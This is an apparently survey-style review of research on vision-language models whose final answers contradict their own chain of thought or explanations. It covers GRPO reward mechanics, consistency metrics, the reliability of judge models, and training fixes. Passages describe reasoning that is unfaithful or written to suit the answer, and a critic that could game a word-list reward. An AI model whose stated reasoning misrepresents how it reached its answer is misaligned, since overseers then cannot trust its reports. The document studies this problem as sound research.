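In some cases the raters sided with the model. Two Memotion 2 memes have the reference label "not sarcastic", but Gemma 3 27B labelled one of them sarcastic and Qwen2.5-VL-72B the other. Qwen's explanation was that its meme mocks the idea of age limits on simple pleasures. Both raters agreed or strongly agreed that the two explanations met all seven criteria. The e-ViL scoring rule gives no credit for explaining a wrong label, so both explanations would have scored zero.

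The reference labels are uncertain. In Memotion 2, each label is the majority vote of three crowdworkers, so one of them may have agreed with the model. The three FigMemes annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a label can differ from the reference without being wrong.

This makes over-interpretation hard to define. Gemma's reading of Success Kid and Qwen's reading of the age-limit meme both depart from the reference, and both explanations support their labels, so only human judgement can separate the far-fetched reading from the reasonable one. The raters also saw the model's explanation when they judged each meme, which may have made an unusual reading seem more natural. Nobody asked the people who posted the memes what they had meant.

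### The cost of more formal explanations

Every prompt in the meme study asked for an explanation, so the results can't show whether this request affected the labels. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, made that comparison on ordinary image classification. Their prompts showed one or five labelled pictures for each of two to four classes, such as flower species or dog and cat breeds, and asked the model to classify a new picture. They used five conditions:

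1. The label alone.
2. A short explanation in ordinary language.
3. A list of visible features.
4. Features plus IF–THEN rules for the classes, and a check of which rule applies.
5. Statements in description logic, a formal language for defining categories that a computer can check.

In conditions 2 to 5, the explanation came before the label, the reverse of the meme study's order. The table gives the percentage accuracy in each condition.

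| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| Ordinary language | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Features | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
| Rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
| Description logic | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

Mean accuracy fell at every step, mostly because of Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest model. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues take the fall as evidence that explaining and deciding together is harder than deciding alone, but the results for individual models support a narrower claim. Without Qwen3 VL 8B, the mean drops by only about 0.8 percentage points between the first condition and the last, and the differences for the other three models are mostly within the margin of error. Adding an explanation in ordinary language barely lowered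 accuracy.

The formal explanations were also lower in quality. A judge model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, scored both kinds from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Logical coherence averaged 4.84 for ordinary language and 2.97 for description logic. On the formal task, Qwen3 VL 8B scored 5.00 for conciseness but 1.09 for specificity, so its statements were short and nearly empty. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate the form of a logical argument without including relevant visual detail. They think this happens because developers don't train models to write formal logic while classifying images, though they didn't test this.

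Coherent explanations in ordinary language tended to accompany correct labels, with a rank correlation of 0.36. For explanations in description logic, the correlation was only 0.04, so a reader could learn almost nothing from their coherence about whether the label was correct.

### Putting the explanation first

Asking for the explanation before the label might prevent contradictions like the one about Success Kid, but it can introduce other errors. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, showed models pictures from the Middle East and North Africa, each with one true statement and two plausible false ones. For one picture, the true statement identifies a traditional dagger called a khanjar, and a false one calls it a ceremonial sword. They measured how often a model that had accepted the true statement also accepted at least one false one. Reasoning before answering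 often raised this rate, especially in Arabic and its dialects, while answering first and then giving evidence generally lowered it.

Asking for the explanation first doesn't prevent contradictions either. Liang and colleagues also put their question about the orange airport vehicles to Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training, using a JSON format with the explanation first. The model described utility vehicles for ground crews and said they were not police cars, "shuttles for passengers" or part of air traffic control. It then answered "shuttle". This could mean a shuttle for staff, but the explanation had nearly ruled out every option on the list, and the model still had to choose one.

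## Video and mathematics models whose final answer departs from their reasoning

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before answering. This method scores a model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. For questions about videos, diagrams and mathematics, the score often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Models trained this way usually answer more questions correctly, but their answers can contradict the reasoning just before them.

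*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which VL-Rethinker, an open model trained with reinforcement learning, had to measure a line against a ruler. The model reasoned that the line ended between the 5 cm and 6 cm marks, closer to 5, and concluded that it was about 5 cm long, but gave 4 as its final answer.

### How GRPO scores a response

Many of these models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question:

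1. The current model generates a group of G responses, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
2. A program gives each response a reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which shows how far the response did better or worse than the rest of its group.
4. Training makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of responses with negative advantages less likely.

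For response i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in a response has the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning or to the final answer.

The update maximises the average, over all responses and tokens, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function removes any benefit from pushing this ratio outside a narrow range, which keeps each update small. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a fixed earlier version, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

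An invented example shows what this reward overlooks. In a video, a cook rinses a pan and leaves the tap running. The model has to predict the next action, and the correct option is B, "turn off the tap". Option C is "add oil to the pan". The model generates four responses:

| Response | Option the reasoning supports | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, with sound reasoning | B | 1 | +1 |
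| 2 | C, with bad reasoning | B | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | B, with sound reasoning | C | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | C, with bad reasoning | C | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Response 2 gets the same positive advantage as response 1, although response 2's reasoning supports the wrong option. Response 3 gets the same negative advantage as response 4 because its final letter is wrong, so training makes its sound reasoning less likely.

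In this group, the sound reasoning and the bad reasoning each occur once with a positive sign and once with a negative sign, so the effects on each roughly cancel. This leaves pressure to answer B after either kind of reasoning.

Sound reasoning normally leads to the right answer more often than bad reasoning, so it tends to receive higher advantages over many groups. But this difference shrinks as the model gets better at choosing the right letter without sound reasoning. If all four answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no signal for improving the reasoning, however bad it is.

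### Consistency after training

In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on first-person videos of everyday tasks. The model had to choose what the person did next, and the wrong options were actions from elsewhere in the same video.

In this pilot study, GRPO raised accuracy from 38.4% to 52.3% on videos like those used in training, and from 31.3% to 46.7% on the most varied test set. But GPT-4.1, used as a judge, found that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. In one video about golf, the reasoning suggested moving the ball to the tee, but the final answer was "hit ball with club".

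Chen and colleagues also examined attention maps, which show how strongly the model weights each part of the image as it generates text. The trained model gave more weight to important objects, such as the ball on the tee, even when its reasoning didn't mention them. They conclude that GRPO mainly improved perception. Attention maps are weak evidence of what an answer depends on, but this result fits the idea that visual information can reach the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

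Chen and colleagues give no rate for the model before training, so we can't tell from the 57.9% figure alone whether GRPO reduced consistency. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare consistency before and after GRPO in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B already trained on written examples of reasoning, then applied GRPO. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was consistent with its reasoning.

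| Test | Consistency before GRPO | After GRPO | Accuracy before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 85.2% | 81.3% | 68.0% | 70.4% |
| MMVU (specialist questions about videos) | 82.3% | 79.7% | 61.3% | 60.8% |

Consistency fell on both tests, but accuracy rose only on MathVista. Human experts also checked 50 responses per test. The share they judged consistent fell from 88% to 82% on MathVista (three responses) and from 86% to 82% on MMVU (two responses). These drops agree with the judge's results but are too small to add much certainty.

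Huang and colleagues also sorted the MMVU responses of Video-R1-7B, which another team had trained with a variant of GRPO. In 18.4% of them, the reasoning was correct but the answer was wrong, as in response 3 of the example above. Only 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a correct answer, as in response 2.

The model answered 62.9% of the questions correctly. If the sorting is accurate, about half of its wrong answers followed correct reasoning. Taking the answer from the reasoning would have raised accuracy to 62.9 + 18.4 − 2.5 = 78.8%. However, judging whether reasoning is correct requires checking it against the video, which is harder than judging whether it matches an answer.

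Jia and colleagues provide clearer evidence that rewarding only the answer can make the problem worse. They counted all correct answers, then only those that agreed with the model's own reasoning, and averaged the results over five tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct and consistent | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
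| After GRPO with a reward for the answer only | 53.8% | 47.1% | 6.7% |

Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning rose by only 1.8 points. About 60% of the gain therefore came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support. On MathVision, one of the five tests, more than 20% of the trained model's responses were inconsistent, and the rate increased as training continued.

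This doesn't happen in every project. Jia and colleagues tested nine other open reasoning models, and the share of correct but inconsistent answers ranged from 1.2% to 5.6%. Six of the nine had a lower share than Qwen2.5-VL-7B had before training. Some had learned from more than final answers. Perception-R1, which had the lowest share, also received rewards for describing the image accurately.

### Shuffling the options

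Huang and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. The rates above use one of these, the CoT (chain of thought) and Answer Consistency Rate (CACR), which is the share of responses that the judge accepted.

The Option Shuffling Consistency Rate needs no judge. The researchers keep the image or video and the model's reasoning, change the order of the options, and ask the model for a new answer. If M is the model, x the image or video, t the reasoning, q the question with its options and S(q) the same question with the options shuffled, the rate over N responses is

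OSCR = (1/N) × Σ 1[M(x, q, t) = M(x, S(q), t)]

The expression in square brackets counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. The idea is that reasoning about the content of the options should lead to the same choice wherever that choice appears in the list. GRPO raised this rate on all three video tests:

| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% |
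| VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% |

On MMVU, GRPO lowered the judge-based rate by 2.6 percentage points but raised the shuffling rate by 18.4 points.

The low shuffling rates come largely from how the reasoning ends. The written examples in the earlier training stage often ended with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)", and the model learned to do the same. Suppose the reasoning correctly identifies a swimmer and ends with "the answer is (C)", where C is "swimming". After shuffling, "swimming" is option A and "running" is option C. A model that relies on the last sentence will answer C again and fail the test, even though its original reasoning and answer were correct and a judge would have called them consistent.

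The results fit this explanation. A model guessing at random among four options would choose the same content about 25% of the time, but on TempCompass this happened only 5.9% of the time. Something must have moved the answers away from their original content, as copying the old letter would.

A high rate is also hard to interpret. The model still has access to the video when it answers the shuffled question, so it could ignore the reasoning and work out the same answer again.

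### How reliable the judges are

Most of these findings depend on a judge model, so its errors matter. Jia and colleagues manually checked 100 of their judge's decisions, 20 from each test. The judge detected inconsistencies with over 85% recall and over 90% precision.

At 85% recall and 90% precision, missed cases and false positives nearly cancel, so a reported inconsistency rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of 10 × 0.90 / 0.85 = 10.6%. But both estimates are rough. If 15 of the 100 responses were inconsistent, for example, one more missed case would lower recall by almost seven percentage points.

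Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, carried out a larger check of a judge model, Qwen3-32B, against human judgments. Three people judged each of 600 responses for consistency, and all three agreed on 92.3% of them. The model matched the human majority on 91.8%. It flagged 167 of the 175 responses that the majority considered inconsistent (95% recall), but it also flagged 41 that the majority considered consistent (80% precision). It therefore rated 65.3% of responses as consistent, compared with 70.8% for the human majority.

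That gap of 5.5 percentage points is larger than either drop in Huang and colleagues' judge-based results. A judge that is equally strict with two models can still rank them correctly. The ranking becomes less reliable if training changes how a model writes, because the judge's errors may change too.

Qwen3-32B and two other judge models all gave the same verdict on 89–94% of responses, depending on the test. This makes it less likely that the results depend on which judge was used, although different models can make the same mistakes.

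### Why the rates can't be compared

The rates of 57.9% and 79.7% are not enough to conclude that Chen and colleagues' training did more damage than Huang and colleagues', because the two studies used different questions, judges and training data. They also asked the judges different things. Reasoning too vague to justify an answer fails Chen and colleagues' test of sufficient support, but it may not contradict the answer.

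| Study | What the judge looked for | Responses included in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the reasoning sufficiently supports the answer | All |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether the answer is consistent with the reasoning | All |
| Jia and colleagues | Whether the conclusion of the reasoning matches the answer | All for the inconsistency rate; only correct answers can count as "correct but inconsistent" |
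| Zhao and colleagues | Whether the last judgment in the reasoning matches the answer | All |

Small differences in a judge's instructions can change whether it rates a response as consistent. In an algebra problem from Jia and colleagues, a model solved 2z − 15 = 7 and correctly got z = 11. It then wrote that 11 wasn't among the options and that the correct value was 12, and chose the option with 12. Jia and colleagues' judge rated this response inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues told their judge to allow revisions and consider only the last judgment before the answer. Under that rule, the same response would probably count as consistent.

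Under their instructions, a response with no final answer also counted as inconsistent, while one with no reasoning counted as consistent. A model that often stopped early or skipped its reasoning would therefore get a different score, even though neither behavior is a contradiction.

### Misleading captions and inserted reasoning

Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when text conflicts with a picture. They tested five open models that other teams had developed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, on tasks such as counting objects and judging which of two is closer. In one condition, a false caption preceded the question. In another, the researchers inserted a false statement at the start of the model's chain of thought and let the model continue. They call consistency between the label and the explanation "faithfulness".

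Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. The content of the text caused the drop, not the presence of extra words, since the caption "This is an image." made little difference and a correct caption raised accuracy.

When a false statement is inserted into a model's reasoning, the model can be both correct and consistent only if its reasoning goes on to reject the statement. If the model accepts the statement, its answer will be wrong but consistent with the reasoning. If it answers from the picture while its reasoning continues from the false statement, the answer will be correct but will contradict the reasoning.

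The open models often gave correct answers that contradicted their reasoning. Those that best resisted the false statements were also the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions. On one unaltered question, about how many curtains a room had, the reasoning repeatedly concluded that there was one, but the model chose the option for two.

False captions also produced mismatches. One caption led ViGoRL-Spatial, a model trained to link its reasoning to places in the image, to reason and answer that some shelves were closer to the camera than some books. When the researchers added "But I could be wrong." after the caption, the model changed its answer to the books, which was correct, but its reasoning still described the shelves as closer.

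Another experiment suggests why a model's answer can so easily depart from its reasoning. The researchers replaced the chain of thought with a short, uninformative sentence and asked for the answer. Across five models and five tests, accuracy changed by less than 2.3 percentage points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by more than 5 points in the other two. The models rarely needed written reasoning to reach their usual accuracy on these fairly simple visual questions.

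Four closed models, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, lost less accuracy and were much more consistent. Their reasoning often acknowledged the misleading text, and sometimes corrected it. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers couldn't insert text directly into these models' reasoning and instead instructed them to begin with the false statement. The closed models also reason privately before they produce visible text, so the judge may have read reasoning written after the model had settled on an answer, which would make it easier for the reasoning and answer to agree.

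To follow the change over time, Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves. A response earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.1 for the format alone and 0 otherwise. As training continued, accuracy generally rose while consistency fell, even on unaltered questions. Results varied widely between repeated runs, sometimes more than between training datasets, so the size of the decline in any single run means little.

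Chen and colleagues blamed the decline in consistency partly on the KL penalty, which they thought restricted long reasoning more than short answers. When they removed the penalty, consistency rose from 57.9% to 70.0%, and accuracy also improved. But consistency also fell in Zhao and colleagues' runs, which used no KL penalty, so the penalty may make the problem worse but isn't necessary for it.

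Adding true and false captions and reasoning to the training data made the model better at resisting false captions. It helped less with inserted reasoning and didn't stop the decline in consistency. Rewarding consistency directly helped preserve it, but combining that reward with the altered data caused new problems.

### When the reasoning contradicts itself

Reasoning often doesn't support a single answer, though the comparison so far has assumed that it does. In *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) searched 110,948 chains of thought from four open reasoning models, including two versions of Qwen3-VL, for incompatible descriptions of the same feature in the same image. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly described a beach sign as pointing left, but later in the same chain of thought it wrote that all the signs pointed right.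 Its final answer followed the second description.

Such conflicts appeared in 42% of the chains, excluding cases where the model openly corrected itself or was only considering a possibility. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the conflicts from the text, and human annotators agreed with it on 98.7% of 800 chains. The annotators could see Claude's judgments, which may have raised agreement, so the 98.7% isn't directly comparable with the 91.8% in Zhao and colleagues' study.

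The models often returned to the image while reasoning, but their later descriptions were no more accurate than earlier ones. Between one description and the next, the relevant detail changed from correct to wrong in 4.2% of cases and from wrong to correct in 4.0%.

The final answer nevertheless tended to match the later description. When a correct description was followed by a wrong one, the answer matched the wrong one in 68.9% of cases and the correct one in 24.6%. When the wrong description came first, the answer matched the later, correct one in 81.4% of cases.

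This pattern alone doesn't show that order affects the answer, because the later description may reflect an answer the model was already likely to give. To test whether order itself matters, Ma and colleagues took a correct and a wrong description from the same chain and added both at the end, in either order. In some versions, they replaced the second description with a true but unrelated one. In others, they added a hint that the descriptions disagreed, without revealing which was correct.

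| Text added after the reasoning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct description, then wrong one | 20.9% |
| Wrong description, then correct one | 82.8% |
| Correct description, then unrelated one | 89.4% |
| Wrong description, then unrelated one | 13.9% |
| Correct, then wrong, then hint | 66.6% |
| Wrong, then correct, then hint | 81.8% |

Reversing the order of two sentences changed accuracy by 62 percentage points. The first sentence could still determine the answer when the second was unrelated, so the model was not simply ignoring it. But the first sentence lost most of its influence when the second contradicted it.

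These answers clearly depended on the text, whereas removing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The two findings are compatible, since a model may be able to answer from the image alone and still follow a direct statement about the image placed just before the answer. The studies also used different models, and Ma and colleagues selected cases where the reasoning already contained a conflict.

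Conflicts of this kind make the consistency rate harder to interpret. If the answer follows the last description, a judge that checks only the final conclusion will mark the response as consistent. But a reader of the whole chain will find an earlier statement that contradicts the answer and may be correct.

The hint was useful because it prompted the model to reconsider without giving it the answer. Ma and colleagues built a system called PINC that adds such hints automatically. Two small language models search the completed reasoning for conflicting descriptions and identify the feature on which they conflict. If they find a conflict, PINC discards the answer, adds the hint and lets the original model continue. PINC raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on questions where the earlier analysis had found conflicts and by 4.1 points overall, while increasing the amount of generated text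 by about 9–13%. A general reminder to check for conflicts, added to every response, raised overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. But PINC doesn't remove the conflicting sentences, so anyone who reads the full reasoning will still see both descriptions.

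## Training models so that reasoning and answer agree

An answer-only reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so an obvious remedy is to also reward reasoning that supports the answer. Three of the teams that measured the mismatch in 2025 tried this, with methods called GRPO-CARE, ACRE and AutoRubric. All three trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and kept GRPO's comparison within a group of responses, but each added something different to the reward.

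### Three ways to reward agreement

For GRPO-CARE, Chen and colleagues check the reasoning with a reference model, a copy of the model in training that changes slowly. Every ten training steps, the copy's weights move about 0.5% of the way towards the current model's. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model in training generates a group of responses, and the program selects the correct ones.
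2. The program gives the reference model the video, the question and the reasoning from each selected response. It records the average probability that the reference model assigns to the answer's tokens, and counts anything above 0.95 as 0.95.
3. A response earns a bonus of 0.5 if its value is at least the average for the selected responses, minus 0.01.

Only correct answers can earn the bonus, because Chen and colleagues didn't want to encourage reasoning that is consistent but wrong. But if a group contains just one correct response, that response always earns the bonus, since the program compares it only with itself. The method also drops the KL penalty.

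ACRE turns the option-shuffling test into a reward. The model gives a second answer from the same reasoning after the options move, and Huang and colleagues add a reward that depends on both answers:

| The two answers | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Same and correct | 1 |
| Different, and one is correct | 0.9 |
| Same and wrong | 0.3 |
| Different and both wrong | 0 |

A response earns the 0.9 whichever of its two answers is correct. Huang and colleagues chose 0.9 and 0.3 because other values gave lower accuracy on MMVU, the test of specialist questions about videos. They also report results on MMVU, so the gain there may be slightly inflated.

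AutoRubric scores reasoning steps against a rubric, a list of checkpoints for a particular problem. To write the rubrics without human help, Jia and colleagues had a lightly trained version of the model attempt each training problem eight times. A problem got a rubric only if more than three attempts were correct, in which case a text-only language model compared them and listed the steps they shared. This produced rubrics for 67% of the problems, with an average of 3.5 checkpoints each. Two graduate students rated a sample of 100 rubrics at 4.18 out of 5.

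During training, a judge model reads the reasoning without the image and decides which checkpoints it meets. The reward is

r = λ × r_answer + (1 − λ) × r_rubric

where r_answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, r_rubric is the share of checkpoints met, and λ sets the balance. The rubric doesn't directly test for agreement. But reasoning that includes the steps common to several correct solutions will usually point to the correct answer.

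### Four responses under each reward

The invented example of the cook who leaves the tap running shows how these rewards differ. The correct option is B, and the four responses have base rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose GRPO-CARE's reference model gives "B" a probability of 0.9 after response 1's sound reasoning and 0.3 after response 2's bad reasoning. The average is 0.6, so only response 1 earns the bonus. The rewards become 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.65. The advantages are

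(1.5 − 0.625) / 0.65 = +1.35

(1 − 0.625) / 0.65 = +0.58

(0 − 0.625) / 0.65 = −0.96 for each wrong answer

The table adds the other two methods. For ACRE, the assumption is that the second answer always follows the reasoning. For AutoRubric, the assumptions are that λ is 0.5, that sound reasoning meets every checkpoint and that bad reasoning meets none.

| Response | Answer only | GRPO-CARE | ACRE | AutoRubric |
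|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound reasoning for B, answer B | +1 | +1.35 | +1.02 | +1.41 |
| 2. Bad reasoning for C, answer B | +1 | +0.58 | +0.88 | 0 |
| 3. Sound reasoning for B, answer C | −1 | −0.96 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 4. Bad reasoning for C, answer C | −1 | −0.96 | −1.38 | −1.41 |

GRPO-CARE now gives response 1 a larger advantage than response 2. The advantages of the two responses with sound reasoning, 1 and 3, sum to 1.35 − 0.96 = +0.39, compared with zero under the answer-only reward. But response 2 still has a positive advantage, and response 3 is penalised exactly as much as response 4, even though response 3's reasoning is sound.

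ACRE reduces the penalty on response 3 because the second answer can correct the first one's error, but it barely separates response 1 from response 2. AutoRubric separates them clearly and gives response 3 no penalty, but both results depend on a rubric that can distinguish sound reasoning from bad.

A bonus also matters when every answer in a group is correct, because the answer-only reward then gives no signal. If two of the four responses earn GRPO-CARE's bonus of 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the bonus count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

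### Results of the three methods

GRPO-CARE raised the consistency rate from 57.9% to 82.4%, according to GPT-4.1, which played no part in the reward. Accuracy on the hardest level of the video test rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. Part of this came from dropping the KL penalty, as Chen and colleagues' comparisons show:

| Training | Consistency | Accuracy, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.9% | 46.7% |
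| GRPO without the KL penalty | 70.0% | 51.3% |
| Bonus proportional to the reference model's probability | 80.3% | 50.6% |
| Bonus when the reference model regenerates the correct answer | 86.4% | 49.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 82.4% | 53.4% |

The bonus itself therefore accounts for about half of the gain in consistency and less than a third of the gain in accuracy. The version with the highest consistency was less accurate than the one trained with neither the bonus nor the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of regenerating answers.

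ACRE's gains in consistency are smaller when measured against the model before reinforcement learning than against the model trained with ordinary GRPO. On MathVista, the test of mathematics with images, the consistency rate was 85.2% before reinforcement learning, 81.3% after GRPO and 87.5% after ACRE. On MMVU, the corresponding rates were 82.3%, 79.7% and 82.8%. Human experts who checked 50 MMVU responses per model found 86% consistent both before reinforcement learning and after ACRE. ACRE's main effect on MMVU was therefore to prevent the drop in consistency that occurred with GRPO.

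ACRE had a larger effect on how consistent answers were when the options were shuffled. The share of MMVU answers that stayed the same rose from 49.8% with GRPO to 74.6% with ACRE. ACRE rewards something close to this consistency, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. Average accuracy over three video tests rose from 61.5% to 63.7%, with most of the gain on MMVU. Training took 24% more computing time.

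AutoRubric did more for agreement. Compared with an answer-only reward, it raised the share of answers that were both correct and consistent from 47.1% to 53.2%, averaged over five tests, and overall accuracy from 53.8% to 55.3%. Correct answers that the reasoning didn't support fell from 6.7% of responses to 2.0%, below the 3.8% before training. With a judge that scored the reasoning without a rubric, only 49.4% of answers were correct and consistent, so the checkpoints mattered more than having a judge. Each training step took about 40% longer.

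### Balancing agreement against accuracy

Work in 2026 has concentrated on stopping the two rewards from interfering with each other. For *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models with answer-based rewards and had GPT-5 label about 719,000 of the models' responses. When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. Huang and colleagues had found the reverse on MMVU. If the answer is usually more accurate, a model that becomes consistent by changing its answers to match its reasoning could lose accuracy.

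Cao and colleagues used some of these labels to train a small text classifier that scores agreement during training. It matched GPT-5's labels on 87% of test items, but only 81% in mathematics. They then normalised the task reward and the consistency reward separately before combining them:

A = α × (r_task − mean_task) / std_task + β × (r_cons − mean_cons) / std_cons

The table compares this with adding the two rewards first, as GRPO normally would, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. CVBench tests visual perception, including spatial relations.

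| Training | CVBench: inconsistent | CVBench: accuracy | MathVista: inconsistent | MathVista: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency reward | 8.1% | 77.8% | 9.9% | 67.9% |
| Rewards added first | 1.2% | 76.1% | 0.5% | 68.1% |
| Rewards normalised separately | 7.4% | 78.2% | 6.5% | 69.3% |

Adding the rewards together nearly eliminated inconsistency but gave lower accuracy than normalising them separately. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the effect shown in the example of four correct answers. Late in training, the responses in a group differ little in correctness, so differences in consistency dominate the advantages. Separate normalisation kept the accuracy but removed much less of the inconsistency, partly because the weight β was small (a twentieth of α for CVBench).

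More agreement also did not make consistent answers more likely to be correct. On MathVision, a harder mathematics test, the share of responses that were consistent and correct rose from 9.1% to 15.5%, while the share that were consistent but wrong rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. About 23% of consistent responses were correct before the change and 22% after it. This breakdown counts many more responses as inconsistent than the headline rate does, possibly because it includes responses without a usable answer. Some of the increase in consistency may therefore come from the model finishing more of its answers.

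Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, set a minimum level of agreement and let training adjust the weight on it. Their target was that a judge should find at least 95% of correct responses consistent. After each batch, the weight changes by

0.05 × (0.95 − c)

where c is the share found consistent, and the weight stays between 0 and 5. If c is 0.75, the weight rises by 0.01. Once c passes 0.95, the weight starts to fall and accuracy regains priority. The judge counts only correct responses, since otherwise the model could meet the target with wrong answers and matching arguments.

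Across seven spatial reasoning tests, inconsistency fell from 26.1% with an answer-based reward to 1.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. Kancheti and colleagues trained the model with one judge and evaluated it with another, GPT-5.4, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned to satisfy the training judge.

Consistent reasoning can still misread the image, so Kancheti and colleagues rewarded grounding separately, using a judge with access to the image to check each sentence. The share of accurate sentences rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. Training with the consistency target alone brought inconsistency lower, to 0.5%, but accuracy was also a point lower.

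Another option is to multiply the rewards for quality and consistency. *MOCC-R1* (2026), which trains a multimodal model to respond as a counsellor, reduces the reward for a good response when its reasoning is inconsistent, but never below a fixed fraction. A response with no reward for quality gets nothing for consistency. In Kancheti and colleagues' experiments, a simpler form of multiplication worked badly, leaving 19.6% of responses inconsistent and lowering accuracy to 63.5%.

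In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) have a judge read all the correct responses to a question together and rank them, instead of giving each an absolute score. Each response earns one point for every response ranked below it and half a point for every tie, divided by the number of comparisons. Subtracting the group's average gives the added reward. With one response on top, two tied and one at the bottom, the added rewards are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent was 47.4% with an answer-only reward, 52.3% with each response scored separately, and 54.7% with rankings. Rankings also gave more stable rewards when the researchers repeated the judging on the same responses.

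All these results come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the gain for larger models is unclear. Jia, Zhang and Jiang compared models of 3 and 7 billion parameters trained with an answer-only reward. The larger model less often gave a correct answer with inconsistent reasoning, but the rate rose in both models during training. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the consistency reward worked less reliably on the smaller models. For one with 2 billion parameters, inconsistency on MathVision rose from 47.0% to 54.8%.

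### OS-Oracle: judging actions on a screen

The same mismatch occurs in models that check the work of other models. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic trained to evaluate agents that operate computers and phones. The critic receives the task, the earlier steps, a screenshot and the agent's proposed action, then writes a reason and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the action is correct. During GRPO training, it sometimes gave reasons that supported an action and then answered "No".

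Wu and colleagues added a reward for agreement between the model's reason and its judgment, based mainly on word lists. A program counts approving terms in the reason, such as "relevant" and "valid", and disapproving ones, such as "incorrect" and "error". If there are more approving terms, the judgment should be "Yes". If the counts are equal, a language model classifies which judgment the reason supports. Agreement made up 5% of the total reward, and accuracy made up 90%.

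On 738 test actions, consistency rose from 90.5% to 99.6%, while accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.3%, or about six actions. The fall is too small to show that the new reward did harm, but the results show no sign that greater consistency improved the judgments.

The consistency figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues measured consistency with the same rule they used to reward the critic. A critic could score well by choosing words from the right list. The rule could also misclassify a reason such as "there is no error here", which contains a disapproving word but expresses approval of the action.

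### Reasoning written to suit the answer

A model could earn most of these rewards without using its reasoning. For example, it might choose "turn off the tap" from the video and then write a good argument for that option. The argument supports the answer, the answer stays the same after shuffling, and the reasoning may meet every checkpoint. GRPO-CARE's reference model doesn't rule this out either, because it can use the video as well as the reasoning.

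*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the objection precise, using language models trained on synthetic problems. A problem e₁ leads to an intermediate result e₂, which leads to the answer f₂(e₂). A model can write the correct e₂ and the correct answer even if it works out the answer directly from e₁. Showing that it uses the written step requires replacing e₂ with a result that doesn't follow from e₁. The answer will then change to f₂(e₂) for the new e₂ if the model reasons step by step, and stay the same if it ignores the step.

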